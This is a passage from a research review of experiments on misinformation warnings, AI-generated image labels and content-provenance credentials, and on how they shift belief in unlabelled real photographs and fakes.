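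They offer two explanations. The warning may make people think about misleading information, so that they trust everything a little less. It may also produce what memory researchers call the "tainted truth" effect. Eyewitnesses warned that they may have picked up false information sometimes overcorrect, and then identify fewer true details than unwarned witnesses.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran a larger test with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook site. Each group saw fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, in either a common version or one the researchers had designed to avoid side effects. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements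 on a four-point scale.

In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. Four of the six also lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four versions lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, while only the two fact-checks lowered belief in the false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly in the same direction but too small to distinguish from zero. The redesigned versions did no better than the common ones.

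Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much true and false news people normally see. In the United States, a fact-check that named the person behind a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. If unwarranted doubt is as bad as unwarranted belief, the fact-check does more good than harm only for someone who sees fewer than about three true claims for each false one. Hoes and colleagues point out that most people see far more reliable news than misinformation, and conclude that wide exposure to such interventions could do more harm than good.

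When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, the effects had disappeared. Their plain tips for spotting false news, the version closest to the message in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, did not measurably lower belief in true statements in either the United States or Poland. In a later *Author Correction*, Hoes and colleagues disclosed funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, and one author's commercial affiliation.

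The wording of a warning also seems to matter. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* describes an experiment with two banners at the top of a page of search results. Google's own banner about quickly changing results had no effect on trust in accurate results. The researchers' own "source reputation" warning lowered the average trustworthiness rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. The drop remained after the researchers controlled for whether the page contained any misinformation.

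*Striking the balance between fake and real* (2023), an American experiment with 1,105 people, compared ordinary warnings about misinformation with warnings that also mentioned how much honest information there is. Neither had a direct overall effect on how well participants told true information from false. The warnings could still have made participants more sceptical in general, because people who come to doubt true and false items equally are no worse at telling them apart.

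### A deepfake warning above a real video

Only one pair of experiments in this group used video. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed participants a short political clip, sometimes with a warning above it. The warning said computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say the clip was fake.

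In the first experiment, an actor gave a speech as an invented politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Ternovski and colleagues made a deepfake of the same speech, and assigned 1,396 people to see the real clip or the deepfake, with or without the warning. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video.

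Without the warning, participants could not tell the real clip from the deepfake. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real clip by 0.73 points, about half a standard deviation. A useful warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more than of the real clip, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. More people dropped out of the group that saw the real clip with no warning than out of the other groups, so Ternovski and colleagues calculated the uncertainty using worst-case assumptions about how the dropouts would have answered.

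Because an unknown politician with an odd policy might make anyone suspicious, the second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip might well have surprised them. The warning raised suspicion by 0.26 points (about a fifth of a standard deviation), and the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake rose from 24.2% to 34.6%.

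The warning also changed what people believed about Romney. Participants who had seen it were 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer "true" when asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, although the recording showed that he had.

These are the largest effects on real items in this group of studies, but the position of the warning may explain part of them. It appeared directly above the clip, where viewers could reasonably wonder why it was there, so it may have worked like a mistaken label on that video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously attached misinformation labels could reduce the credibility of authentic content, which would fit this reading. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, perhaps long before they see a political video, and that the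 effect might fade in between. They add that heavy news coverage could also make it stronger.

Even without a warning, almost a quarter of the participants agreed that the real Romney clip was a deepfake, so some distrust of real media exists without labels or warnings.

### Doubt that was there already

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, measured that starting point for news. They combined data from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, and used only groups that had received no intervention.

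Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. Across all the studies, people were also somewhat more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. For example, if participants rate 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones as accurate, they are wrong about half of the true stories and a fifth of the false ones, so they err towards scepticism by 30 percentage points.

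The bias rose from 0.23 for plain headlines to about 0.45 for headlines with a picture, and to about 0.56 when there was an introductory sentence as well. These figures come from different studies, so something else about the studies could explain the increase. Pfänder and Altay suggest that the social media format itself may make people wary. Politics mattered more, as participants showed no clear bias about news that suited their own side but a bias of 0.58 about news that suited the other side.

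Part of this scepticism may come from how researchers choose the false stories. Most studies take them from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick claims that are plainly wrong and easy to reject. In three studies that collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, participants erred towards belief. The bias towards scepticism also depended on the answer scale. It was about 0.5 in studies with a four-point scale, which Clayton and colleagues also used, and close to zero in studies with seven points.

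A researcher who finds that people doubt unlabelled real footage therefore can't assume that labels caused the doubt. People may already have been doubtful, particularly if the footage embarrasses their own side.

### Why specific marks and general warnings work in opposite directions

A label on a particular item makes readers suspicious of that item, and they take the lack of a label on other items as a sign that those are credible. A general warning makes readers more suspicious of everything. In the formula for missing labels, labelling particular items raises w, the share of fakes that have a label, and a general warning lowers r, the share of items that the reader assumes to be real.

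The effects of a general warning and of labels on fakes can cancel out. Suppose a general warning leads a viewer to assume that 60% of a feed is real instead of 80%. If no real item has a credential and labels cover 60% of the fakes, the chance that an unlabelled item is real rises back to 79%.

In Clayton and colleagues' data, the general warning alone lowered belief in true headlines by 0.12 points. Belief in unmarked true headlines was about 0.05 points higher in the group that saw both the warning and some "Rated false" tags than in the group that saw neither, and about 0.03 points higher with "Disputed" tags. The tags appear to have cancelled the warning's effect, but only the "Rated false" result was statistically significant, and it was one of several comparisons.

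The same reasoning explains why fact-checks can have either effect. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, tagged and unmarked headlines appeared in the same list, so readers could take a missing tag as a good sign. Hoes and colleagues showed people fact-checks first and then asked about unrelated statements. Fact-checkers had apparently not looked at those statements, so participants had no reason to think the statements had passed a check. The fact-checks therefore worked like a general warning.

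"TRUE" stamps lower belief in unmarked items in a third way, by raising a, the share of real items with a mark in their favour. A campaign that promotes credentials could combine this effect with that of a general warning. For example, an advertisement that says fakes are everywhere and tells people to look for the "cr" pin would lower r and could also make viewers overestimate a. Both changes would make an authentic clip without a pin seem less credible.

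### From headlines to footage

Most of these experiments asked whether a claim was accurate, not whether a recording was real. Participants could judge a headline partly from what they already knew about politics. Still, labels seem to affect belief in claims and the credibility of pictures in the same direction. In the second experiment of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, AI labels lowered the credibility of images by 0.34 standard deviations and belief in the claims the images implied by 0.25.

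Viewers of footage have less to judge it by than readers of headlines do. People separated true headlines from false ones fairly well in Pfänder and Altay's data, but Ternovski and colleagues' participants could not tell a real clip from a deepfake of it. People who cannot judge a clip by its content will probably rely more on what surrounds it, including labels, warnings and the lack of them. Marks and warnings might therefore raise or lower the credibility of unlabelled footage more than that of headlines. The results for deepfake warnings fit that expectation, but the position of the warning could also explain them.

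However, video may not be a special case. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Washington University in St. Louis, describes two survey experiments conducted in autumn 2020 with 5,724 respondents. They found little evidence that deepfake videos are better at fooling voters than other kinds of fake news. If viewers respond to fake video much as they do to fake text, they may also respond similarly to warnings about each.

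A bigger difference is who applies the mark. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that Snopes had not checked the headlines without a "TRUE" stamp, which was not the publishers' fault. A photographer usually decides whether to attach a credential, so viewers may see its absence as a choice and wonder what the photographer had to hide. The headline experiments did not test whether people would make an exception for a bystander whose phone cannot attach a credential.

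Participants also knew more about the marks than ordinary viewers do. They had just read what a missing stamp meant and that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. People scrolling through videos online have to guess what share has been checked, and their guess may change with each news story about deepfakes. Almost all of the experiments measured reactions within minutes. The effects that Hoes and colleagues found disappeared within a week of a single exposure, but people who see labels every day may either grow used to missing labels or learn to distrust media without them.

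## Experiments that label some AI images and test the unlabelled ones

An AI label describes only how a picture was made, while a fact-checker's warning is about a claim. Several research teams have tested whether AI labels have the same side effect as those warnings on the items around them. These experiments label AI images but give real ones no credential. In the formula for missing labels, w (the share of AI-made media with an AI label) is therefore above zero, and a (the share of real media with a credential) is zero. The formula then predicts the implied authenticity effect for both unlabelled fakes and real photographs.

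### Labels on half of the fakes

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this prediction in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026). In April 2025 they recruited 877 German Instagram users through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and showed each of them 12 mock Instagram posts. Six had images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. The other six had genuine photographs from news outlets' accounts, such as one of Donald Trump in a safety vest. The posts showed no likes or comments, and the account names were blurred.

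A control group saw no labels. In each of two other groups, three of the six AI images had a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. For every post, participants answered whether the event in the image had taken place, on a scale the researchers converted to run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images that had them by about 0.09, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Unlabelled images were rated 0.019 more authentic in the groups that saw labels, a change about a fifth as large. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 0.006 to 0.031, so it is probably real but small.

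Participants raised their scores for unlabelled images much less than a careful viewer would have. Labels covered half of the AI images and none of the real ones, so the formula doubles the odds that an unlabelled image is real. Unlabelled real photographs scored about 0.63 on average, and unlabelled AI images about 0.27. If those scores are treated as probabilities, doubling the odds raises them to 0.77 and 0.43. The actual gains were 0.024 and 0.011, which would fit a belief that labels covered 5 to 10% of the AI images. The instructions that Pawelczyk and colleagues describe did not give the share of AI images that were labelled, so participants had to guess.

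The article defines exposure to labels in two ways, as seeing at least one label at any point and as having seen one before the image in question. Under the second definition, the "exposed" ratings come later in the survey on average, so any drift in people's answers during the survey would mix with the effect of the labels.

The participants were also unusually young and confident in their internet skills. Their average age was 31, only 2.3% were 55 or older, and they rated their own skills at 4.3 out of 5. The gain for unlabelled images shrank with age and, according to the fitted estimates, would disappear for people about a decade older than the average participant. This result is exploratory, and a separate comparison of younger and older participants found no reliable difference.

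### Did the real photographs gain, or the fakes?

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a statistically significant gain of 0.024 for real photographs, which is welcome. The gain for unlabelled AI images, which would help forgers, was 0.011 and not statistically significant.

The data don't support the conclusion that labels help only the real photographs. Real photographs gained 0.012 more than AI images, with a standard error of 0.013, so the data fit anything from AI images gaining about 0.01 more than real ones to AI images gaining about 0.04 less.

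The study was too small to settle this. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 15 percentage points, more than ten times the difference in question. Detecting a true difference of 0.012 four times out of five would have required roughly nine times as much data. Adding participants alone might not have been enough, because there were only six images of each kind and their ratings varied widely. For example, the unlabelled Tyson picture scored 0.39, and an AI image of British police and imams scored 0.11.

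The two possibilities have different consequences for platforms, but labelling seems fairly beneficial under both. If labels lower belief in labelled AI images by about 0.09 and raise belief in unlabelled ones by 0.011 to 0.019, average belief in AI images falls once between a tenth and a sixth of them are labelled. In the accuracy experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, the equivalent threshold for fact-checkers' tags was about a quarter. This assumes that the rise in belief in unlabelled items is the same however many are labelled, which nobody has tested. Pawelczyk and colleagues also caution against looking only at ratios, since even a small rise in belief could do harm across a very large number of unlabelled fakes. They advise platforms to label as many AI images as possible.

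### Suspicion that cancels the gain

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect in a much larger sample. In two survey experiments, 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. Respondents who saw labels on only some of the AI images rated unlabelled content as more authentic. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, and they reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

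Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, in *It Works When It Works* (2025), found much less in two online experiments with political images. AI labels made people think that humans had been less involved in making an image, but had no effect on whether people thought the image was true or said they would engage with it.

In the follow-up experiment, participants saw labelled synthetic images and then unlabelled synthetic ones. The labels had almost no overall effect on whether people thought a human had made the unlabelled images. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancelled out: the labels implied that unlabelled images were more authentic, but seeing labelled fakes also made people more sceptical of the images that followed.

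The two effects can cancel out in the formula, as they can with general warnings, but here the labels cause both. They raise w, and they may lower r, the share of the feed that viewers take to be real, by reminding viewers how many fakes there are. If labels cover 30% of the AI images, a fall in r from 80% to 74% cancels the gain from the higher w.

The total would also be near zero if neither effect existed, so this account depends on how well the researchers could separate the two. The two effects may not always balance. If the scepticism were stronger, AI labels could make unlabelled real photographs less credible even if no image carried a credential. The follow-up did not test this, because all its unlabelled images were synthetic. The only direct evidence comes from the German experiment, where the net effect for real photographs was slightly positive.

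### False claims next to real photographs

The experiments so far mostly asked about pictures, but the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about the claims that pictures accompany. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the EU each judged 24 social media posts, six for each combination of real or AI image and true or false claim. Real photographs accompanied true claims (for example, that somebody had tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington) and false ones (that a previously unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl). AI images also accompanied true claims (that Lady Gaga would be in the second season of *Wednesday*) and false ones (that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham). Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

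The control group saw no labels, but the researchers told them that some posts might contain AI images. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images and on nothing else. In a third group, four AI images lacked the label and four real photographs wrongly carried it. The main analysis combined the two groups that saw labels and compared them with the control group.

Labels helped participants reject false claims with AI images, raising the rate of correct rejection from 82.1% to 84.9%. But labels also reduced belief in true claims with AI images, by about 5 percentage points for a typical post, based on the odds ratios in the researchers' model.

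Belief in false claims shown with real photographs rose by roughly 3 points. An AI label might be expected to have this side effect on old-fashioned misinformation, in which somebody puts a false caption on a genuine picture. The photograph of the Chernobyl animal had no label because it was real, and some participants apparently took the missing label as support for the claim.

Belief in true claims with real photographs did not measurably change. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 3, so the study could have missed an effect as small as the one in the German experiment. One in six of the real photographs that the combined groups saw was wrongly labelled as AI, which would hide part of any gain.

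Neither a label nor its absence gave any information about whether a claim was true, because half of the claims next to AI images were true and so were half of those next to real photographs. The researchers had considered that labels might help by making people think harder about accuracy, but people seem to have used the labels themselves to judge the claims. Their score for telling true claims from false ones, on which zero means guessing, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Their confidence did not change.

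Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations for the extra belief in false claims. People may assume that the platform labels everything false, so an unlabelled post must have passed some check. Or the labels may draw people's attention to AI and away from other forms of deception. The second explanation does not involve any reasoning about missing labels. If it is right, more complete labelling might not help, because people would still overlook other forms of deception.

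Participants in all groups were also skeptical. Judging by their average scores, they believed about 40% of the true claims and about a quarter of the false ones. Belief in true claims could have risen a lot, but the missing AI label did not noticeably raise it. The labels neither harmed nor much helped people who post real pictures with honest captions, and they slightly helped people who post real pictures with dishonest ones.

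### Real photographs with a mistaken AI label

In the group that saw labelling errors, some labels were on the wrong images and a third of the AI images had no label. These participants were more likely than those who saw only correct labels to believe claims shown with AI images, whether the claims were true or false. This is what one would expect if people follow the labels.

For posts with real photographs, the differences were in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from zero. Belief in true claims was about 2 points lower when some of the photographs were mistakenly labelled. That figure is an average over all six such posts, only two of which were mislabelled. If those two accounted for the whole drop, belief fell by 5 or 6 points for each, about as much as it fell for true claims whose AI images were correctly labelled. The experiment had too few such posts to confirm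 this.

In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, an AI label made viewers perceive less human involvement in an image, whether or not AI had made the image. Viewers seem either not to check the label against what they can see or to be unable to do so successfully.

People also find it hard to notice errors in a labelling system. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether some real photographs had been wrongly labelled. The share who said yes was 52.8% in the group where a third of the real photographs had been, and 48.9% in the group where none had. The question may have prompted some people to say yes, but the similar figures suggest that most were guessing.

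Before the survey, the same researchers held five online discussions with 18 people from the United States and the EU. A few participants were surprised that a real photograph could get an AI label. Half worried more about unlabelled AI images than mislabelled photographs, because the AI images could misinform or frighten people. A few thought a mislabelled photograph would be easier to correct, since other pictures of the same event would probably exist. That may be true of a widely photographed event such as a football match, but not of an incident that one person filmed.

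One group agreed that mislabelled historical photographs could make people question events such as 9/11 or the Holocaust. Others worried that artists could be falsely accused of using AI, and one group wanted an appeals process for creators. Some creators had already pushed Meta into rewording its label.

In the survey, 47.5% of participants considered unlabelled AI images and mislabelled real images equally bad, 33.6% thought unlabelled AI images were worse, and 17.4% thought mislabelled real ones were. Most expected users to lose trust in a labelling system if they noticed even rare mistakes, but 75.7% still wanted such labels on real platforms. People who want labels and also expect mistakes may not realise how much they rely on the labels, although 58% of participants thought labels had influenced their answers.

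### Why the experiments disagree

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "False" label, and participants did not treat the two labels as equivalent. They were sceptical because they assumed that AI had written the whole item without human supervision.

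As Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, these experiments found no spillover onto unlabelled headlines. The table sets this result beside the others.

| Study | What people saw | What they judged | Effect of labels on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Real and AI images in mock Instagram posts | Whether the event happened | Up 0.019 on a 0 to 1 scale |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Political news posts | Authenticity, belief and sharing | Authenticity up |
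| Sanderson and colleagues | Political images | Origin, truth and engagement | Near zero for the origin of synthetic images |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Posts with real and AI images | Whether the claim was true | False claims with real photographs up, true ones unchanged |
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Accuracy and sharing | None |

**Text or image.** Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that misinformation in pictures may affect people differently from misinformation in text. A missing label might matter more for pictures because an unlabelled picture seems to be a camera's record of something that happened, while an unlabelled headline seems to come from a human writer, who readers know can lie. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the near-zero result of Sanderson and colleagues also came from images.

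**Label wording.** Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which describe how an item was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may deceive. *Labeling AI-generated media online* compared the two in its first experiment, in which 3,223 Americans each saw one misleading AI image. Belief in the post's claim fell by 0.14 standard deviations with the label "AI-Generated", by 0.23 with "False" and by 0.27 with "Manipulated". In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, a label combining both kinds ("generated using artificial intelligence" and "could mislead people") lowered belief by 0.34. Each participant saw only one post, so these experiments could not measure effects on unlabelled posts.

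In the German experiment, by contrast, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered perceived authenticity by almost exactly the same amount. This may be because participants shown the "Misleading" label also read, in smaller print, that the post contained AI-generated media and might be misleading, so both labels described how the media was made. Pawelczyk and colleagues had predicted that the harsher label would have a larger effect on unlabelled images, but the test they report compares the effects on labelled ones.

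Wording may still matter, since the lack of a "Misleading" label suggests that somebody has checked the content, while the lack of an "AI-generated" label suggests only that a camera took the picture. But wording does not explain the disagreement about headlines, because Altay and Gilardi used "AI-generated", as did Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

**Outcome measured.** An AI label describes an image's origin, so its side effects should be strongest when researchers ask about origin or whether an event happened, and weaker when they ask about claims. The first experiment by Sanderson and colleagues supports this, because labels changed people's views of an image's origin but not of its truth. The two studies that found a rise in perceived authenticity also fit, as does the lack of spillover on how accurate people judged headlines to be. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about claims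 and found a spillover, while the follow-up by Sanderson and colleagues asked about origin and found almost no spillover. This explanation is the most useful of the four, but it fails for two of the five studies.

In theory, an unlabelled image should gain more credibility when a larger share of AI images is labelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half of their AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labelled all of them in the group with correct labels, so a missing label proved that a photograph was real. For a participant who understood this, the missing label was a reason to trust the picture but not its caption, yet it was false captions that gained credibility. Neither team varied the share while keeping everything else the same. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also had a group that saw labelling errors, but it can't isolate the effect of the share because it had fewer labels on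 AI images and also some on real ones.

The results may also differ because control groups were more suspicious in some studies than in others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues warned their control group about AI images, so every group was on guard and the labels could add little scepticism. That would leave mainly the implied truth effect. Where the control group hears nothing about AI, labels also alert participants to fakes, and the resulting scepticism may cancel out the implied truth effect. A researcher could test this by varying the warning and the labels independently.

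The effect may also usually exist but be too small to detect reliably. In the headline experiments, the "AI-generated" label had a third of the effect of a "False" label. If the spillover is about a fifth of the direct effect, as in the German experiment, it would be about a fifteenth of the effect of a "False" label on the headline that carries it. Even an experiment with nearly 5,000 participants could easily fail to detect an effect that small.

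### Unlabelled real photographs, and what would change if some had badges

None of these experiments found that AI labels made unlabelled real photographs less credible. In the German experiment, their perceived authenticity rose by 0.024. In the survey about claims, belief in true captions next to real photographs stayed the same. On this evidence, a platform that labels AI images and does nothing else is unlikely to cause the implied falsity effect, and may slightly reduce existing doubts about real photographs.

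Participants in the German experiment doubted even real news photographs, giving them an average score of only 0.63. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found similar doubt among 2,870 British adults, who read a news article illustrated with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. The photograph came with or without a credit, and the AI image with or without a label. Many people believed that even the real photograph was AI-made. Those who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and rated the outlet's quality lower by about as much, even when the photograph was real.

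People who already distrust an outlet may be quicker to suspect its photographs, so the suspicion itself may not cause all of that gap. Adena and colleagues also found that people remembered the image's origin poorly, and that the labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about it. If a photo credit cannot convince readers that a news agency's picture is real, a more technical badge may not either.

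The experiments that found no loss of credibility for unlabelled photographs did not certify any photographs as authentic. In that setting, unlabelled images could only gain credibility, but they can lose it once some real photographs have a badge.

Suppose the German experiment had also used "taken with a camera" badges, on three of the six real photographs, alongside AI labels on three of the six AI images. An unlabelled image would then be as likely to be real as it was with no labels at all, so the gain from the AI labels should disappear. With badges on five of the six real photographs, the odds that the remaining one is real should fall to a third of their level without labels. A careful viewer who would have given it a 0.63 probability of being real should now give it 0.36, although it is just as genuine as the other five.

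Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest adding a label such as "Human-made" to remove the unwanted gain for unlabelled fakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend certifying authentic content, and point to YouTube, which shows the notice "Captured with a camera" when a video's signed record supports it. Both proposals would make labels more informative on average, but they would also leave some real images without a label while others had one, a situation neither experiment tested.

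Viewers might react much less than the formula suggests. In the German experiment, people responded to labels on half of the AI images as if the labels covered at most a tenth. If they discounted badges on real photographs by the same factor, the figure for the unlabelled sixth photograph would fall only from 0.63 to about 0.61. But viewers might also overreact. In the experiment with fact-checkers' "TRUE" stamps, people became less willing to share unstamped true headlines even though a missing stamp gave them no reason to.

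## Experiments that put credentials on real images

A few research teams have put credentials or similar marks on genuine images, which the experiments with AI labels never did. Most were testing how much a mark adds to the credibility of the image that carries it, so their results are only indirect evidence about unmarked images.

### Four levels of detail under news photographs

*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments. In October and November 2024 the polling company YouGov recruited 6,114 adults, about 2,000 each in Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw phone-style previews of six news articles, each with a headline, an opening paragraph and a photograph. Three came from an outlet with a high trust rating in the participant's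 country and three from one with a low rating. In Britain these were BBC News and The Sun. Most of the articles were about finance and economics, which the researchers chose because people rarely have strong political feelings about them.

Some participants saw the photographs with no credential. Others saw a small "Content Credentials" badge below each one, or a summary with the photographer, date, place and a note on edits. Others saw a full panel, which added an explanation of how the picture had been verified and a specific account of the edits. After each set of three previews, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they generally trusted information from that outlet. They also rated whether its images were fair, accurate and unbiased (image credibility), and how clear it was who had made each picture, when, and with what changes (transparency). The first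 row of the table gives average ratings without a credential, and the other rows show how much higher the ratings were with one.

| Shown below the photograph | Trust in the outlet | Image credibility | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.91 | 4.06 | 3.12 |
| Badge only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Summary | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The large rise in transparency is unsurprising, because participants could read the answers to those questions off the panel. The rise in trust is more interesting, because the articles and outlets stayed the same. Trust rose with each added level of detail, and between no credential and the full panel it rose about 0.16 points more for the less trusted outlets. The gain did not vary measurably with age, gender, political views or general trust in the media.

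The badge alone raised trust much less than the panel did, and in the United States it did not raise trust at all. In practice, most people would see only the badge, because the usual design hides the details until somebody clicks. Trattner and colleagues recommend that design, and acknowledge that the prominent labels in their experiment probably produced larger effects than a working news site would.

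Participants also could not check the information in the panels. The researchers took most of it from the outlets and picture agencies, but invented some details when the real ones were not public and used the same placeholder text for edits throughout. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to seeing a detailed record. A forger who could produce an equally detailed panel might well get the same benefit.

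### A gain for marked images or a loss for unmarked ones

A gap of 0.50 between photographs with a full panel and photographs with nothing could arise in two ways. Suppose people who had never seen a credential would rate their trust in an outlet at 3.9, and the panel raises this to 4.4. The whole gap is then a gain for the outlet with credentials. Suppose instead that they would rate it at 4.2, the panel raises this to 4.4, and people who have seen panels elsewhere lower their rating of an outlet without them to 3.9. The gap is still 0.50, but 0.30 of it is now a loss for the outlet without credentials, which is the implied falsity effect.

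The design of the experiment limits how large such a loss could be. All three photographs in a set had the same version of the credential, so nobody saw both labelled and unlabelled photographs from the same outlet. Any contrast was between the two sets, since most participants saw a different version with each outlet. For example, a participant might have seen BBC articles with full panels and then articles from The Sun with no credentials.

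About half of the participants saw one set without credentials. If the order of the sets was random, about half of that group saw the unlabelled set first, so credentials on the other set could not have lowered their ratings of it. For a loss to explain the whole 0.50-point gap for the full panel, the people who saw the unlabelled set second would have had to mark it down by about a full point, nearly as much as the 1.05-point difference in trust between the high-rated and low-rated outlets. Most of that gap is therefore very likely a real gain for the labelled images. The 0.13-point gap for the badge alone is harder to interpret, because a drop of about a quarter of a point among those who saw the unlabelled set second would be enough to produce it.

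Trattner and colleagues tested for some order effects, but not for whether people trust an unlabelled set less after seeing a labelled one. They found no difference in trust between participants who saw the high-trust outlet first and those who saw the low-trust outlet first. Both groups would have included the same number of people who saw an unlabelled set after a labelled one, so even a large loss of trust in unlabelled sets would have left the two averages equal. They also found that the order of the article previews did not matter, but that test covered ratings of all four versions, so it was not designed to pick up a fall confined to unlabelled sets.

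They also asked about trust in each outlet before showing any articles, and analysed the change. The results were similar, with gains of 0.10, 0.31 and 0.48 for the three levels of detail. But these gains are again relative to the group with no credentials, so they could reflect rising trust in the labelled groups or falling trust in the unlabelled one. Telling these apart would require the change in the unlabelled group alone, split by whether participants had already seen credentials on the other outlet.

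The researchers have published their data, so anyone can now make that comparison. It would compare roughly 1,500 ratings of unlabelled sets seen first with roughly 1,500 of unlabelled sets seen second. Judging by the precision of the published estimates, it would probably detect a loss of about 0.17 points or more.

Even a clear answer would be about trust in a news outlet, not whether people believe a particular photograph is real. A missing credential is also better evidence against an outlet than against a passer-by whose old phone may not be able to add one.

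### Incomplete and invalid records

Feng and colleagues had tested credentials on social media posts three years earlier, with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants used a working imitation of Twitter with nine posts, seven containing images and two containing videos. Five posts made claims that matched the image or video. The other four made misleading claims. For example, one paired a genuine photograph of a meteor passing over a volcano with the claim that the meteor had fallen in.

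In the first round, no post had a provenance record. Participants rated, on five-point scales, how much they trusted each image or video to give them reliable information and how much they agreed with the claim. The researchers then showed them pictures explaining a new feature, and participants rated the same posts again, this time with an icon on every post that opened a history of the image or video.

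About half of participants saw only normal records. The others saw a mix of normal records, incomplete ones (with a gap in the history) and invalid ones (with signs of tampering). The researchers did not explain these terms because platforms seldom explain new labels. The table shows how trust changed between the two rounds.

| Record in the second round | Claim matched the media | Claim was misleading |
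|---|---|---|
| Normal, like all the others in the feed | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| Normal, with faulty ones elsewhere in the feed | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Records helped participants spot deception. Trust in the two composite images fell by about 0.7 points, since the record showed the original pictures. Normal records did little to raise trust in honest posts. In the feeds with only normal records, the gain was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

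Trust in honest posts with faulty records fell much more, by 0.53 for an incomplete record and 1.14 for an invalid one. The first figure comes from a single news article, and the second apparently does too, so the losses might be larger or smaller for other pictures. People changing their minds on a second look does not fully explain these losses. Trust fell by 0.48 more for the incomplete record and 1.13 more for the invalid one than it did among other participants who saw the same two articles with normal records.

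Neither figure shows what happens to a real photograph with no credential. When a record was incomplete, the icon changed colour and the panel described the record as incomplete, so viewers could see that something was missing. An ordinary unlabelled photograph gives no such signal, and a viewer scrolling past may not think about provenance at all. Unlabelled posts appeared only in the first round, before participants had seen any records in the experiment. Every post in the second round had an icon, so that round could not show whether labelled posts make unlabelled ones seem less credible.

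A broken record may therefore make a photograph seem less credible than a missing one would, although someone who knows what the icon is for might see a broken record as partial honesty and a missing one as a refusal. If a broken record does more harm, a photographer whose record breaks during editing is better off deleting it than publishing it, and deleting it would add another real picture to the unlabelled ones.

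The result closest to implied falsity comes from the first two rows of the table, where Feng and colleagues compared identical posts in the two kinds of feed. Trust in posts with normal records was 0.08 points higher when faulty records appeared elsewhere in the feed, and agreement with their claims was 0.09 points higher. Both differences are small but statistically significant. Participants seem to have judged a record partly by comparing it with the records around it.

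The experiment found only that bad records make good ones look better. By the same reasoning, an unlabelled photograph might look worse beside one with a normal record, but viewers may not make the comparison in that direction. People notice a red warning on one post and may be relieved to see the usual icon on the next, but they may not notice when an icon is missing. Some participants said they would have missed the icons altogether without the introductory pictures.

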